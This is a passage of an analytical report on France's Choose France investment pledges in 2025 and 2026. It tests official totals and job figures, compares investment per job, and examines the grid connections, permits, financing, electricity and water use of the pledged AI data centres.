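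The government did this count itself and defined a finished project broadly. The biggest one was €900 million from the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, of which a third went on clinical trials and research, a third on a new headquarters and a third mainly on a factory extension. The entry for Ecolab, an American water-treatment company, includes $25 million spent in 2017, before the first summit.

The government also credited the projects with more than 11,000 jobs. In one of the finished projects, the staffing agency Adecco recruited 10,000 temporary workers in 2019. The job numbers given for the other finished projects add up to fewer than 1,000, so the government's total appears to include Adecco's temporary workers.

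The 2021 count of €6.5 billion includes €2 billion for the two MSC cruise ships. Without them the figure is €4.5 billion, which matches the total for the first three summits in Business France's current table. The government must have removed the ships later.

This record is a weak guide to 2026 because individual projects can now be much larger. SoftBank's first phase alone is worth about seven times as much as all 36 projects combined. A single withdrawal can also matter far more than the €9 million project did. Fluidstack's withdrawal from Le Bosquel ended a plan with a €10 billion first phase.

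The chapter on "tangible outcomes" since 2018 in the 2026 press kit gives yearly totals and a map of announcements, but no count of finished projects. Business France put the totals under a heading that translates as "announcements and amounts invested". France Diplomatie's *Choose France 2025* (2025) used the same heading for the pledges. In its 5 June summary, Business France likewise described more than 15,600 jobs as "generated", four days after companies had said they hoped to create them.

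The government mostly cites examples to show that pledges are being carried out. Foxconn, Thales and Radiall, which had only begun talks in May 2025, laid the foundation stone of their chip-assembly plant near Bordeaux on the day of the 2026 summit. They expect to start production at the end of 2029 and eventually employ 800 people. Business France also points out that 11 of the 13 companies with earlier data-centre plans have a site.

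Companies that later commit more money are better evidence. The Spanish baker Vicky Foods has created over 150 permanent jobs at Fragnes-la-Loyère and is adding €25 million to an initial €100 million. Tekever, a Portuguese drone maker, doubled its 2025 pledge of €100 million after opening its Toulouse headquarters. But Business France chose which successes to mention, so these examples can't show what share of pledges are completed.

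### New and repeated projects in November 2026

The government was more open about old projects at the two editions of Choose France – Édition France, its summit for French companies. The 2025 figures come from the official press kit, *Un Sommet pour l'investissement en France* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from the economy ministry, as reported in Xinhua's *France : 14,9 milliards d'euros de nouveaux investissements annoncés* (2026).

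| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects presented | 151 | 273 |
| New projects | 30 | 81 |
| Total value | €30.4 billion | €42.5 billion |
| Value of new projects | Nearly €10 billion | €14.9 billion |

About a third of the money was new in both years. The other 192 projects in 2026, worth €27.6 billion, were already public.

News outlets could therefore choose between two totals. RTL's *42,5 milliards d'euros d'investissement, 273 projets, défense du bilan économique d'Emmanuel Macron* (2026) uses the larger in its headline, while 24matins' *Choose France affiche 15 milliards d'euros malgré le climat d'incertitude* (2026) leads with the smaller. The introduction to Euronews' *Nearly €15 billion in new investments announced at all-French Choose France summit* (2026) wrongly attributes the €14.9 billion to all 273 projects, which implies an average of €55 million each. That sum covers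 only the new projects, which averaged €184 million.

The largest project was a €9.5 billion plan by Groupe ADP, which runs the Paris airports, to modernise Charles de Gaulle and Orly. If the government counted it as new, it made up nearly two-thirds of the new money. Either way, ADP could not have made this investment in another country, so the plan is weak evidence that France is attractive to investors.

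The definition of an investment was also looser than at Versailles. For the first edition, the Direction générale des Entreprises accepted large contracts with a French supplier or partner. The MSC ship order, which the government took out of the foreign total, was one such contract.

The Versailles total has no official breakdown into new and previously announced investments, but Nebius's €8 billion and Data4's €5 billion for Escaudain were already public. By the method used in November, at least €13 billion of the €93 billion, or about 14%, would count as repeated, much less than the 65% at the French summit. Most of the rest was new, although SoftBank had published its plan two days early.

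### How many of the 15,600 jobs are in data centres

Business France expects more than 15,600 jobs from the 2026 pledges but doesn't say which kinds of job it counted. SoftBank expects 8,600 construction jobs, the property developer VGP 5,000 direct jobs in its business parks, and Amazon 3,000 permanent jobs. These add up to 16,600, so the official figure can't include them all.

The most likely explanation is that it leaves out construction. The jobs that companies expect to remain afterwards come close to the official total:

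| Source | Jobs |
|---|---:|
| VGP, Amazon and GXO | 9,000 |
| Other companies outside AI infrastructure | About 3,250 |
| Data-centre operations (SoftBank, MGX, Verne and Ardian, Nebius) | 2,050 |
| SoftBank and Schneider's factories in Dunkirk | 350 |
| Phoenix, direct and indirect jobs | 500 to 600 |
| Total | About 15,200 |

This count leaves out Brookfield's 2,400 "indirect" jobs and the 2,500 jobs that Ecolab associates with its €100 million investment in a green-iron plant and a solar-panel factory. The solar company, HoloSolis, is already on Business France's map of earlier Choose France announcements, so its jobs may not be new. Including both figures but excluding VGP would give about 15,100 jobs, so the match is only suggestive.

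Data centres account for 86% of the money and 13% to 17% of the jobs, or between 2,050 and about 2,650 of 15,600. Adding Brookfield's indirect jobs would raise their share of jobs to about a third. More than half of the 15,600 jobs would be in the warehouses and business parks of VGP, Amazon and GXO.

### €50 million a job

The gap is easier to see project by project. The figures below use permanent jobs only.

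| Project | Sum | Jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nebius, Béthune | Over €8 billion | About 120 | €67 million |
| SoftBank, first-phase data centres | €45 billion | About 900 | €50 million |
| Verne and Ardian | Up to €5 billion | About 330 | €15 million |
| MGX and Bpifrance, second site | About €7.5 billion | 700 | €11 million |
| Databricks | Over €258 million | 200 | €1.3 million |
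| Liebherr, Colmar | About €90 million | Over 200 | €450,000 |
| VGP, up to 2029 | €1 billion | 5,000 | €200,000 |
| Amazon | Over €400 million | Over 3,000 | €133,000 |

Each operations job at SoftBank's sites takes about 375 times as much investment as a job at Amazon's warehouses. Nebius's investment per job is even higher because its total includes the chips.

Trendeo, a French firm that tracks investment and job announcements, found the same pattern for 2025. In a report cited in *Data centers* (Montor, 2026), it counted €67 billion of data-centre investment and 2,800 jobs, or €24 million per job. The €67 billion is far more than the data-centre pledges at Choose France 2025, so Trendeo evidently counted other announcements too.

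Investment per job is arguably an unfair test, because data centres and wind farms are expensive to build and need few staff. EDP and Enertrag pledged €2.4 billion for energy projects without promising any number of jobs, and this seems to have drawn no complaints. A small staff is not a failure if the aim is computing power. But Business France put the jobs figure next to the €93 billion, which invites readers to connect the two.

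Another reply is that construction jobs count too. If all 8,600 of SoftBank's construction workers were employed for five years, they would do as much work as its 900 operations staff would in about 48 years. Five years is a generous assumption, since the 8,600 may include people who spend only a few months on site.

The industry also argues that the jobs are unusually productive, with value added of up to €121,000 per job a year, compared with €89,000 in the car industry and €70,000 in food. This average can't be right for an AI campus. To recover €45 billion over 20 years, SoftBank's sites would need at least €2.25 billion of value added a year, or €2.5 million per operations job. Most of that money, however, would go to the people who financed the buildings, many of them outside France.

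### 50,000 jobs by 2030

In a 2025 survey by the trade body France Datacenter and EY, the industry forecast 50,000 direct jobs in 2030, over 90% of them permanent. The forecast is hard to assess because it is unclear how many jobs already exist. According to Montor, some industry sources count 11,300 existing jobs and nearly 28,000 that companies could create by 2030, for a total of about 39,000. EY's figure for 2024 is 30,000 direct jobs.

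Starting from 30,000 jobs, the industry would need to add another 20,000 to meet the forecast. Trendeo's figure of 2,800 jobs for 2025 and the about 2,050 operations jobs pledged in June 2026 make up about a quarter of that, and SoftBank's jobs may not arrive until 2031. The forecast could still come true if the industry counts builders and equipment suppliers as direct employees.

Loup Cellard, a sociologist at the LISN computer-science laboratory, says that operators inflate their job figures by counting contractors and construction workers along with their own staff. His example is Data4's campus at Marcoussis, near Paris, where the company reports 1,100 people but only 15% of them, or 165, work for Data4. That is about eight Data4 employees for each of the campus's 20 buildings.

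This is a little harsh, because a guard or technician who goes to Marcoussis every day has a job there, whoever pays the wages. But even if all 1,100 are counted, the local authority's forecast of more than 2,000 employees a day at Escaudain looks high.

Estimates of indirect jobs vary as much. The industry claims 1.5 for each direct job, while EY's figures for 2024 give 0.61, even counting "induced" jobs (those that depend on employees' spending). Brookfield's 2,400 indirect jobs would require 1,600 direct jobs at Escaudain at the higher ratio and more than 3,900 at the lower one.

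### The balance of factory openings

The French Foreign Ministry lists factories first among the results of France's attractiveness. Twice a year, the Direction générale des Entreprises adds up factory openings and major extensions, then subtracts closures and major reductions. Unlike the summit totals, this count includes only changes that have already happened. An opening counts when the factory first produces something, and a closure when it stops producing.

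The balance fell from +88 in 2024 to +19 in 2025, a drop of more than three-quarters in a year when the summit total almost tripled. Business France attributes the fact that it remained positive to extensions.

The figures show that a record summit total is compatible with a weak year for industry, but not that the pledges were empty. A factory pledged in 2025 would rarely be producing by December, and the count includes French companies, which have their own troubles. Data centres aren't factories, so even a completed SoftBank campus would not change the balance.

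In late October 2026, the statistics office Insee confirmed that business investment had fallen for a fourth quarter in a row, according to 24matins. Macron responded on the day of the November summit by announcing special industrial zones with simpler procedures.

Foreign investors also help keep factories open, which the summit totals don't capture well. In 2025 they took over 48 sites in insolvency proceedings and saved 5,249 jobs, about twice as many jobs as running the data centres pledged in June 2026 is likely to require.

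### Whether foreign data centres make France more independent

The government's other main argument was sovereignty. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, told the Senate in June that digital sovereignty would be an essential issue for the nation, and Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, promised to make it her guiding principle. In the press kit, Business France says the pledges strengthen France's "strategic autonomy" in space, metals, health, food and energy.

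Almost all of these companies are foreign, so sovereignty here has to mean production on French soil rather than French ownership. That is a reasonable definition for a vaccine or a magnet, because a factory in France can keep supplying French customers if trade breaks down. Even then, the owner's government can influence what the factory does. USA Rare Earth's pledge is supposed to contribute to French and European sovereignty, but the company says the pledge is in line with agreements it is considering with the US Department of Commerce.

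Data centres are a harder case because customers depend on more than the building. A National Assembly committee of inquiry found that non-European companies account for more than 90% of the electrical capacity reserved for data-centre projects in France, according to Kloetzli's *Data centers en France* (2026), written for the environmental news site Bon Pote.

The June pledges are similar. Those with a published capacity total roughly 5 GW, and three non-European companies, SoftBank, Brookfield and Phoenix, account for about 85% of that. The share falls to about 71% if Data4, Brookfield's French subsidiary, is counted as European.

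At a G7 lunch on AI on 17 June 2026, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued for European control, saying "You have to control the infrastructure". Macron and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Mensch called France's cheap electricity a strategic asset that the country could squander. Stan (2026) writes in *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* that Mistral wants that electricity to go to European firms instead of American technology giants.

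Mistral would gain from such a rule because it would face fewer rivals for sites and connections. Mistral itself relies on foreign partners, including MGX and Nvidia in the Campus AI venture.

Still, Mensch has a point about scarcity, though it applies more to grid connections than to electricity. France has enough surplus power to supply several gigawatts of data centres without turning European companies away. Sites that can receive a gigawatt within four years are much scarcer, and a company that takes one may hold it for decades. But sites reserved for European AI companies might stand empty, and France would then be turning down paying customers during what RTE calls "overcapacity".

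Some politicians on the left want a moratorium on data centres that are not "sovereign", a demand separate from local objections over land, water and power. They would first have to define "sovereign". Julien Nocetti, a researcher at the French institute IFRI, told Kloetzli that sovereignty means controlling one's most critical dependencies, not complete self-sufficiency. He believes that Europe now depends entirely on non-European companies to store its data, but that nationalising all that infrastructure is unrealistic.

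In the summer of 2026, the US administration ordered Anthropic to temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to its most powerful models. A data centre in Dunkirk would not have protected French customers, because the restriction applied to the model and its American owner. If SoftBank rents its sites to American cloud companies, French customers will be exposed to the same kind of order.

A data centre in France gives the state some power it would not have over one in Ohio. The state can tax and inspect the site, and the owner can't move the building. It could also have asked for more, such as a share of the computing power for European companies, in return for the land, the fast connections and the tax discounts. SoftBank's announcement contains no such commitment.

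## Grid connections, permits and financing, June to December 2026

By early December 2026, Nebius was about to open the first part of its data centre at Béthune. The latest known steps at most of the other large AI projects were studies, consultations or talks.

| Project | Latest known step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, Béthune | Another €250 million raised, first 60 MW due to open in December | 26 October |
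| Phoenix, Lyon | Land, permits and grid connection in hand, construction due to start in July | 13 May |
| MGX and partners, Fouju | Fast-track grid agreement signed in January, environmental review and public meetings | 5 June |
| SoftBank, Le Bosquel | Guarantors appointed for a public consultation | 2 September |
| SoftBank, site not named | "Fast-track status" reported for 1.3 GW | 10 November |
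| Data4, Escaudain | €5 billion plan confirmed, another 12 months of studies and preliminary works | 12 June |
| SoftBank, Bouchain | Preferred bidder, no lease signed | End of May |
| SoftBank, Loon-Plage | Location announced | End of May |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | Capacity announced, exact site not named | 1 June |
| MGX and Bpifrance, second site | Pledge signed, location not chosen | 1 June |

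The Fouju campus was counted in the 2025 total, but it is further along than any other gigawatt-scale campus and gives some idea of how long the others may take.

Béthune and Lyon together have a planned capacity of 258 MW, about 5% of the roughly 5 GW in the June pledges that gave a capacity figure. Their share of the AI infrastructure money is higher, at about 10%, because Nebius's sum includes chips.

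### Le Bosquel starts its public consultation

SoftBank's most advanced site is Le Bosquel. On 17 August, RTE and Silver Bands France Computcenter Bosquel SAS asked the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), which oversees public participation in large projects, to appoint a guarantor for a consultation. The CNDP appointed two on 2 September, according to its *Décision n° 2026 / 77 / LE BOSQUEL AI FACTORY / 1* (2026). Guarantors check that residents get proper information and answers, and then publish a report, but they can't block a project.

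Silver Bands is presumably the project company of SoftBank and Sesterce, whose joint venture won the site in May, although the CNDP's decision names neither. The consultation covers the data centre, its outbuildings and its connection to the very-high-voltage grid. RTE's part in the request suggests that it is already working on the connection, but the joint venture may not have signed a connection commitment, which would require it to pay 30% of the cost.

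The Fouju campus went through the same procedure a year earlier, with a consultation from 13 October to 23 November 2025. The procedure was voluntary because developers did not have to refer data centres to the CNDP, according to Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025). The guarantors, Durand and Gillard, delivered their findings on 22 December in *Rapport de la concertation préalable L121-17 / Campus IA* (2025), and the developers signed their fast-track agreement with RTE on 26 January 2026.

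If Le Bosquel follows a similar course, the joint venture could sign in the first half of 2027. A connection three to four years later would come in 2030 or 2031. That would just meet SoftBank's deadline for the first phase but miss the 2028 opening reported in May, unless the campus starts on the 240 MW that the local authority was offering within about two years.

### Bouchain and Loon-Plage

At Bouchain, the latest known step is still EDF's choice of SoftBank as preferred bidder for 400 MW. In November, EDF was setting up a unit to earn money from its unused land, beginning with former fossil-fuel power stations that it wants to turn into data-centre sites, according to La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026). The unit gives EDF a reason to complete the lease at Bouchain, its most visible project of this kind, and may soon give SoftBank's rivals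 more such sites to choose from.

RTE is expanding the grid around Loon-Plage, but it planned the work before SoftBank arrived. It submitted its proposal in June 2025. In January 2026 the energy regulator, CRE, authorised RTE to build shared connection works in the Dunkirk area before individual customers sign up, with each customer later paying a share of the cost (CRE, 2026).

A second decision followed on 8 February. The Ministère de la ville et du logement's *Arrêté du 8 février 2026* (2026) gives RTE an exceptional authorisation under France's coastal-protection law for a 400/225 kV substation, two double-circuit overhead lines and some partly underground lines across Loon-Plage, Dunkirk, Grande-Synthe and Gravelines. Emmanuel Macron and Masayoshi Son first discussed a French project on 1 April, so neither decision can have been made for SoftBank.

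SoftBank should still benefit, since a stronger local grid makes a large connection easier, but other companies want the same electricity. One group plans an aviation-fuel plant at the port with two 225 kV underground links to a future substation, according to CNDP's *Compte rendu Séance de la formation plénière du mercredi 1er juillet 2026* (2026). At the same meeting, RTE said it connects all applicants without ranking them, except under a separate framework for the 400 kV grid that includes the fast track. Loon-Plage was not one of the five fast-track sites in May, so SoftBank had no announced priority there.

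### Which project received "fast-track status"?

The Chinese newswire Cailian Press reported that SoftBank had obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW data-centre project in France, in a one-sentence item that Eastmoney carried on 10 November as *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026). Cailian Press did not name the site or the authority that granted the status.

The term could refer to RTE's fast-track connection or to the status of "project of major national interest" (PINM), but PINM fits better. RTE's procedure covers connections of 400 MW to 1 GW, so 1.3 GW would be too large for a single connection. It also begins with the state choosing a site, whereas the government grants PINM status to a project, with no upper limit on size. TechRepublic's *SoftBank Plans €75B AI Data Center Buildout in France* noted that SoftBank's May announcement quoted officials on fast-tracked procedures for "strategic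 projects", which also sounds more like PINM.

A third, less likely possibility is that the government has introduced something like the single administrative fast track for both a data centre and its grid connection that the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages recommended in May.

The capacity doesn't settle which site it is, because none of SoftBank's three sites had a planned capacity of 1.3 GW in May:

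- **Le Bosquel** was to have 1 GW, but the local authority had advertised room for 1.4 GW. SoftBank may have enlarged the project.
- **Loon-Plage** was to have about 1.7 GW, judging by what the other two sites leave of the first phase. SoftBank may have reduced it or applied for only part of it.
- **Bouchain**, at 400 MW, is too small.
- **An additional site** is also possible, since Son said in June that SoftBank was evaluating places for another 3 GW.

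Le Bosquel is the best guess, though it is based on one number in one sentence. Its developer had already begun formal procedures, and 1.3 GW would fit on the site. If its capacity rose to 1.3 GW and the first phase stayed at 3.1 GW, Loon-Plage would need only 1.4 GW.

PINM status would ease the planning, permit and grid procedures, but SoftBank would still need the permit, a signed connection agreement and financing.

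### How SoftBank could pay

The first phase costs €45 billion, or about $52 billion at the late-May exchange rate. SoftBank plans to borrow part of it through project financing. If a third of the money were equity, as in Ardian's plan near Paris, SoftBank and any partners would have to provide about €15 billion ($17 billion) themselves. That is a little over half of what SoftBank had invested in OpenAI by the end of May.

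This sum is large, but not impossible for a group of SoftBank's size over five years. It is harder to judge whether lenders will provide the other €30 billion. After SoftBank scaled back its $10 billion loan, webhosting.today's *SoftBank pledged €75 billion to build AI data centers in France* (2026) called the group's ability to fund the French plan "a legitimate question".

Much of SoftBank's wealth consists of stakes in AI-related companies, above all OpenAI and the chip designer Arm, which it can sell or borrow against. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 therefore matters for the French sites, because SoftBank can raise less money when its holdings lose value. Lenders may also become more cautious about whether AI companies will pay rent for the next 15 or 20 years.

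The French sites also compete for money with SoftBank's other projects.

| Project | Capacity | Announced cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stargate, United States | Several sites | $500 billion, shared with partners |
| Ohio campus | 10 GW | $500 billion |
| France, full plan | 5 GW | Up to about $87 billion, without chips |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Up to 1 GW | None given |

These figures can't simply be added up. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* presents the first $500 billion as a joint commitment, and the Ohio sum may include money from tenants and other investors. Still, France is a small part of what SoftBank has promised to help build. Many of SoftBank's infrastructure projects have not yet materialised, according to The Decoder's *SoftBank plans 75 billion euro AI data center buildout in France*.

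Strong political backing could favour SoftBank's American sites if money runs short. The Ohio campus is on federal land, and Bloomberg's *SoftBank’s Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026) describes Son appearing there with the US commerce and energy secretaries. But the campus will need about $33 billion of gas-fired power by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026). In France, SoftBank can buy electricity from a grid with a surplus, so it doesn't have to build power stations. Fluidstack had the same advantage at Le Bosquel but left to concentrate on the United States.

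SB Energy, the SoftBank-backed developer that is supposed to work on the French sites, is looking for outside money. It raised more than $1.8 billion in a year from SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares, and in May it announced plans to list its shares in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). The $1.8 billion would cover only about 3% of the French first phase. SB Energy also has American projects to pay for, including a 9.2 GW gas plant.

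A signed tenant would help more than any of this. TechRepublic noted that SoftBank had not named an anchor tenant or published prices, whereas the Fouju partners already have Mistral.

### Nebius opens with half the capacity it planned for 2026

Nebius has a clearer record of raising money for its French site. On 26 October Mestayer reported that the company had raised another €250 million for Béthune. That is only 3% of the project's €8 billion total. At the project's average of about €33 million per megawatt, the first 60 MW would cost about €2 billion, so Nebius must be relying on other money for most of that cost.

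Nebius now intends to open 60 MW at Béthune in December, half of what the project was due to reach during 2026 under plans from earlier in the year. Such delays are common in construction, and Béthune is still years ahead of the sites that need a new 400 kV connection. But the full 240 MW was due in 2027 or 2028, which leaves Nebius 180 MW to add in that time.

### Fouju, Escaudain and the Paris region

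The campus at Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau, is now a €50 billion project, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an Agence France-Presse report from June. For 1.4 GW, that is nearly €36 billion per gigawatt, similar to Nebius's cost at Béthune, which suggests that the figure includes chips. The €8.5 billion pledge counted at Choose France 2025 covered only the first stage.

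The first stage of the grid connection is for 700 MW from a 400 kV substation linked to two existing lines. In the consultation, LaFibre.info (2025), a French website about internet networks, asked whether RTE would have to build a new line to double the supply to 1,400 MW. If so, the second half of the campus could face another round of studies and objections. As of June, the location of MGX and Bpifrance's second campus had not been announced, so it will have to go through all these stages unless the partners choose a site that is already prepared.

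Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* reports that Data4 confirmed the "launch" of its Escaudain project, but construction had not begun, and the remaining studies and preliminary works were due to last until mid-2027. The campus would be the largest Data4 has built, so its experience with smaller sites may not be a reliable guide to the schedule.

Verne and Ardian want to build in the Paris region, where the grid is under most strain. Ardian expects a connection by 2030, which is possible only if the site is outside the most strained areas or already has an early place in the connection queue.

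### Waits of up to nine years

In the most saturated parts of the Paris region, data-centre operators wait up to nine years for a grid connection. That is longer than they need to obtain permits and build, according to a study by the Institut Paris Region, the regional planning agency, cited in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans* (Loupia, 2026). A company that applied in those areas in December 2026 might not have power until the end of 2035.

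Demand is likely to grow. *Les data centers pourraient mobiliser l’équivalent de huit réacteurs nucléaires en Île-de-France* (Raby, 2026) reports the agency's forecast that installed data centre capacity in Île-de-France could reach 6.5 to 8 GW in 2040, about ten to twelve times the 683 MW of late 2024.

The capacity reserved by data-centre projects across France quadrupled in less than two years. Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026) attributes this figure to The Shift Project, a French energy and climate think tank.

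| Date | Capacity reserved for data centres |
|---|---:|
| End of 2024 | 5 GW |
| November 2025 | 14 GW |
| October 2026 | Nearly 21 GW |

The first figure agrees well with an independent one. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions de la transition numérique* (2026) reports that RTE had signed connections for 4.5 GW by September 2024, counting offers developers had accepted as well as full agreements. The second figure helps explain the 15 GW that Business France described in June as "secured" since the end of 2025. That number most likely measured places in the queue, rather than data centres certain to go ahead.

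Some of the 21 GW will probably never be built. The Institut Paris Region warns of "phantom" projects that can clog RTE's queue, and Sia Partners notes that developers apply before they have decided to invest. When the wait is long, each developer has good reason to apply early, which makes the wait longer for everyone.

The industry also blames the rules. AFNUM, a French digital-industry association, says in its proposals, *Accélérer l'installation d'infrastructures numériques en France* (2026), that a data centre can't open until its full connection capacity is available, even if it needs much less at first. An operator that needs 40 MW on the first day and 200 MW eventually would have to wait for all 200. The rule can't be that strict in every case, since the supply at Fouju and Le Bosquel is due to arrive in stages.

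In response, RTE plans to introduce a "first ready, first served" rule for grid connections in early 2027. According to AtmoGreen Studio's *Data centers en Île-de-France*, RTE is also preparing specific plans for the Paris region, which has 44% of the country's data centres, and the regional authority supports the new rule. The rule should remove some phantom projects, but it won't create capacity where the lines are already full. RTE's new ten-year grid plan won't help soon either, because RTE expects its preparation to take four years in total.

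LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reports that the Shift Project warns that data-centre reservations for grid connections are starting to compete with projects to decarbonise industry. A factory that wants to replace gas or coal with electricity needs the same kind of connection. If RTE doesn't rank applicants, a factory with its financing ready can end up behind a data centre that is still only a plan, at least until the reform takes effect.

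### How much electricity and water

If companies used the 21 GW they have reserved at full power all year, they would consume about 184 TWh, twice what France exported in 2024. The Shift Project, a critic of the boom, has an upper estimate for data centres of 117 TWh in 2050, or an average of about 13 GW. Even it doesn't expect companies to use everything they have reserved.

The Shift Project's estimate challenges the government's argument that France has electricity to spare. The 2024 surplus could supply SoftBank's full plan and several other campuses, but it could not also supply 117 TWh on top of the electric cars, heating and factories that France wants by 2050. But France has more than two decades to build new power stations, and most of the data centres pledged in June are due to open in the next five years.

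The best recent estimate for a single site is for a planned 400 MW data centre at Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux, which was not among the summit's announcements. It would use as much electricity as 730,000 households and as much water as 209,000 people, according to *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest* (Loupia, 2026). The figures come from the association Data for Good, which published an online map of European data centres on 3 December with the journalists' group Investigate Europe and the research firm Hubblo.

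Gauriaguet would have the same capacity as SoftBank's data centre at Bouchain, 400 MW. Running constantly at full power, it would use 3.5 TWh a year, or 4,800 kilowatt-hours for each of the 730,000 households, which is a reasonable average. The electricity figure is therefore plausible as a maximum, since few data centres run at full power all the time. By the same method, SoftBank's 1 GW at Le Bosquel would use as much electricity as about 1.8 million households.

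The water figure is less certain. At 150 litres a day per person, 209,000 people use about 11 million cubic metres a year. The aviation-fuel plant planned at Dunkirk, a large industrial user, is expected to need 1 million. The estimate works out at more than 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is high for cooling alone, so it may include water used to generate the electricity. Consumption also depends heavily on the cooling system, because a site that evaporates water to remove heat needs far more than one that recirculates it in a closed loop.

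For this reason, multiplying the Gauriaguet figure would not give a valid estimate for SoftBank. Without a figure from SoftBank Group, nobody can hold it to its promise to limit water use at Le Bosquel. Residents could use the consultation to ask for one. Official data offer little help because the telecoms regulator, Arcep, tracks only 160 of France's 352 data centres (EGE, 2026).

### Residents object, and the state supports the projects

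The objections at Fouju were about noise, traffic, farmland and the grid connection. The regional environment authority, whose opinions are advisory, called the scale of the campus "extraordinary", which added to some residents' worries. "We're asking ourselves a lot of questions," one of them, Giuliano Del Negro, told Agence France-Presse after a public meeting. Other villagers hope for an economic benefit.

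A project can still face objections after it gets a building permit. The property company Segro planned a smaller data centre, of 75 MW with 33 backup generators, at Le Bourget, near Paris. The previous local administration had granted a permit, subject to more consultation and studies of noise and air pollution. The environment authority then questioned the refrigerant, which belongs to the PFAS family of "forever chemicals", and the plan to recover heat from only 12 of the 75 MW. Segro appears to have removed the project's page from its website, according to Baxtel.

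Opponents have also begun to organise nationally. In September, local groups and environmental organisations were trying to coordinate against the trade body France Datacenter, which had moved faster than they had. They chose SoftBank's plan as their symbolic target, according to La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (2026). The choice is understandable because the plan is the largest and the most closely linked to Macron. It may also draw residents of Le Bosquel, who are mostly concerned about one business park, into a national campaign.

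Developers mostly answer with consultation and local benefits. The Fouju developers invited residents to make proposals as well as ask questions. At Le Bosquel, the head of the local authority, Alain Desfosses, promised a project "carried out in dialogue with local stakeholders", and the joint venture has offered a community centre and a €10 million fund for AI. These benefits don't address noise or water.

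RTE made more specific commitments in its response to a year-long public debate on the future grid. It promised to set up regional committees to protect birds, provide health and electrical checks for livestock farms near its lines, and fund work to bury other cables and improve the landscape. These commitments apply to the power lines, not to the data centres they supply.

The state's position is more awkward. The prefect of the Somme, Rollon Mouchel-Blaisot, said his services had provided "rigorous and independent expertise" during the selection at Le Bosquel, and in the same statement praised the project for its jobs and its support for research. If Le Bosquel has PINM status, the state could also issue the building permit. The council would still have to agree, so it would keep some influence over noise limits, water use and the route of the power lines.
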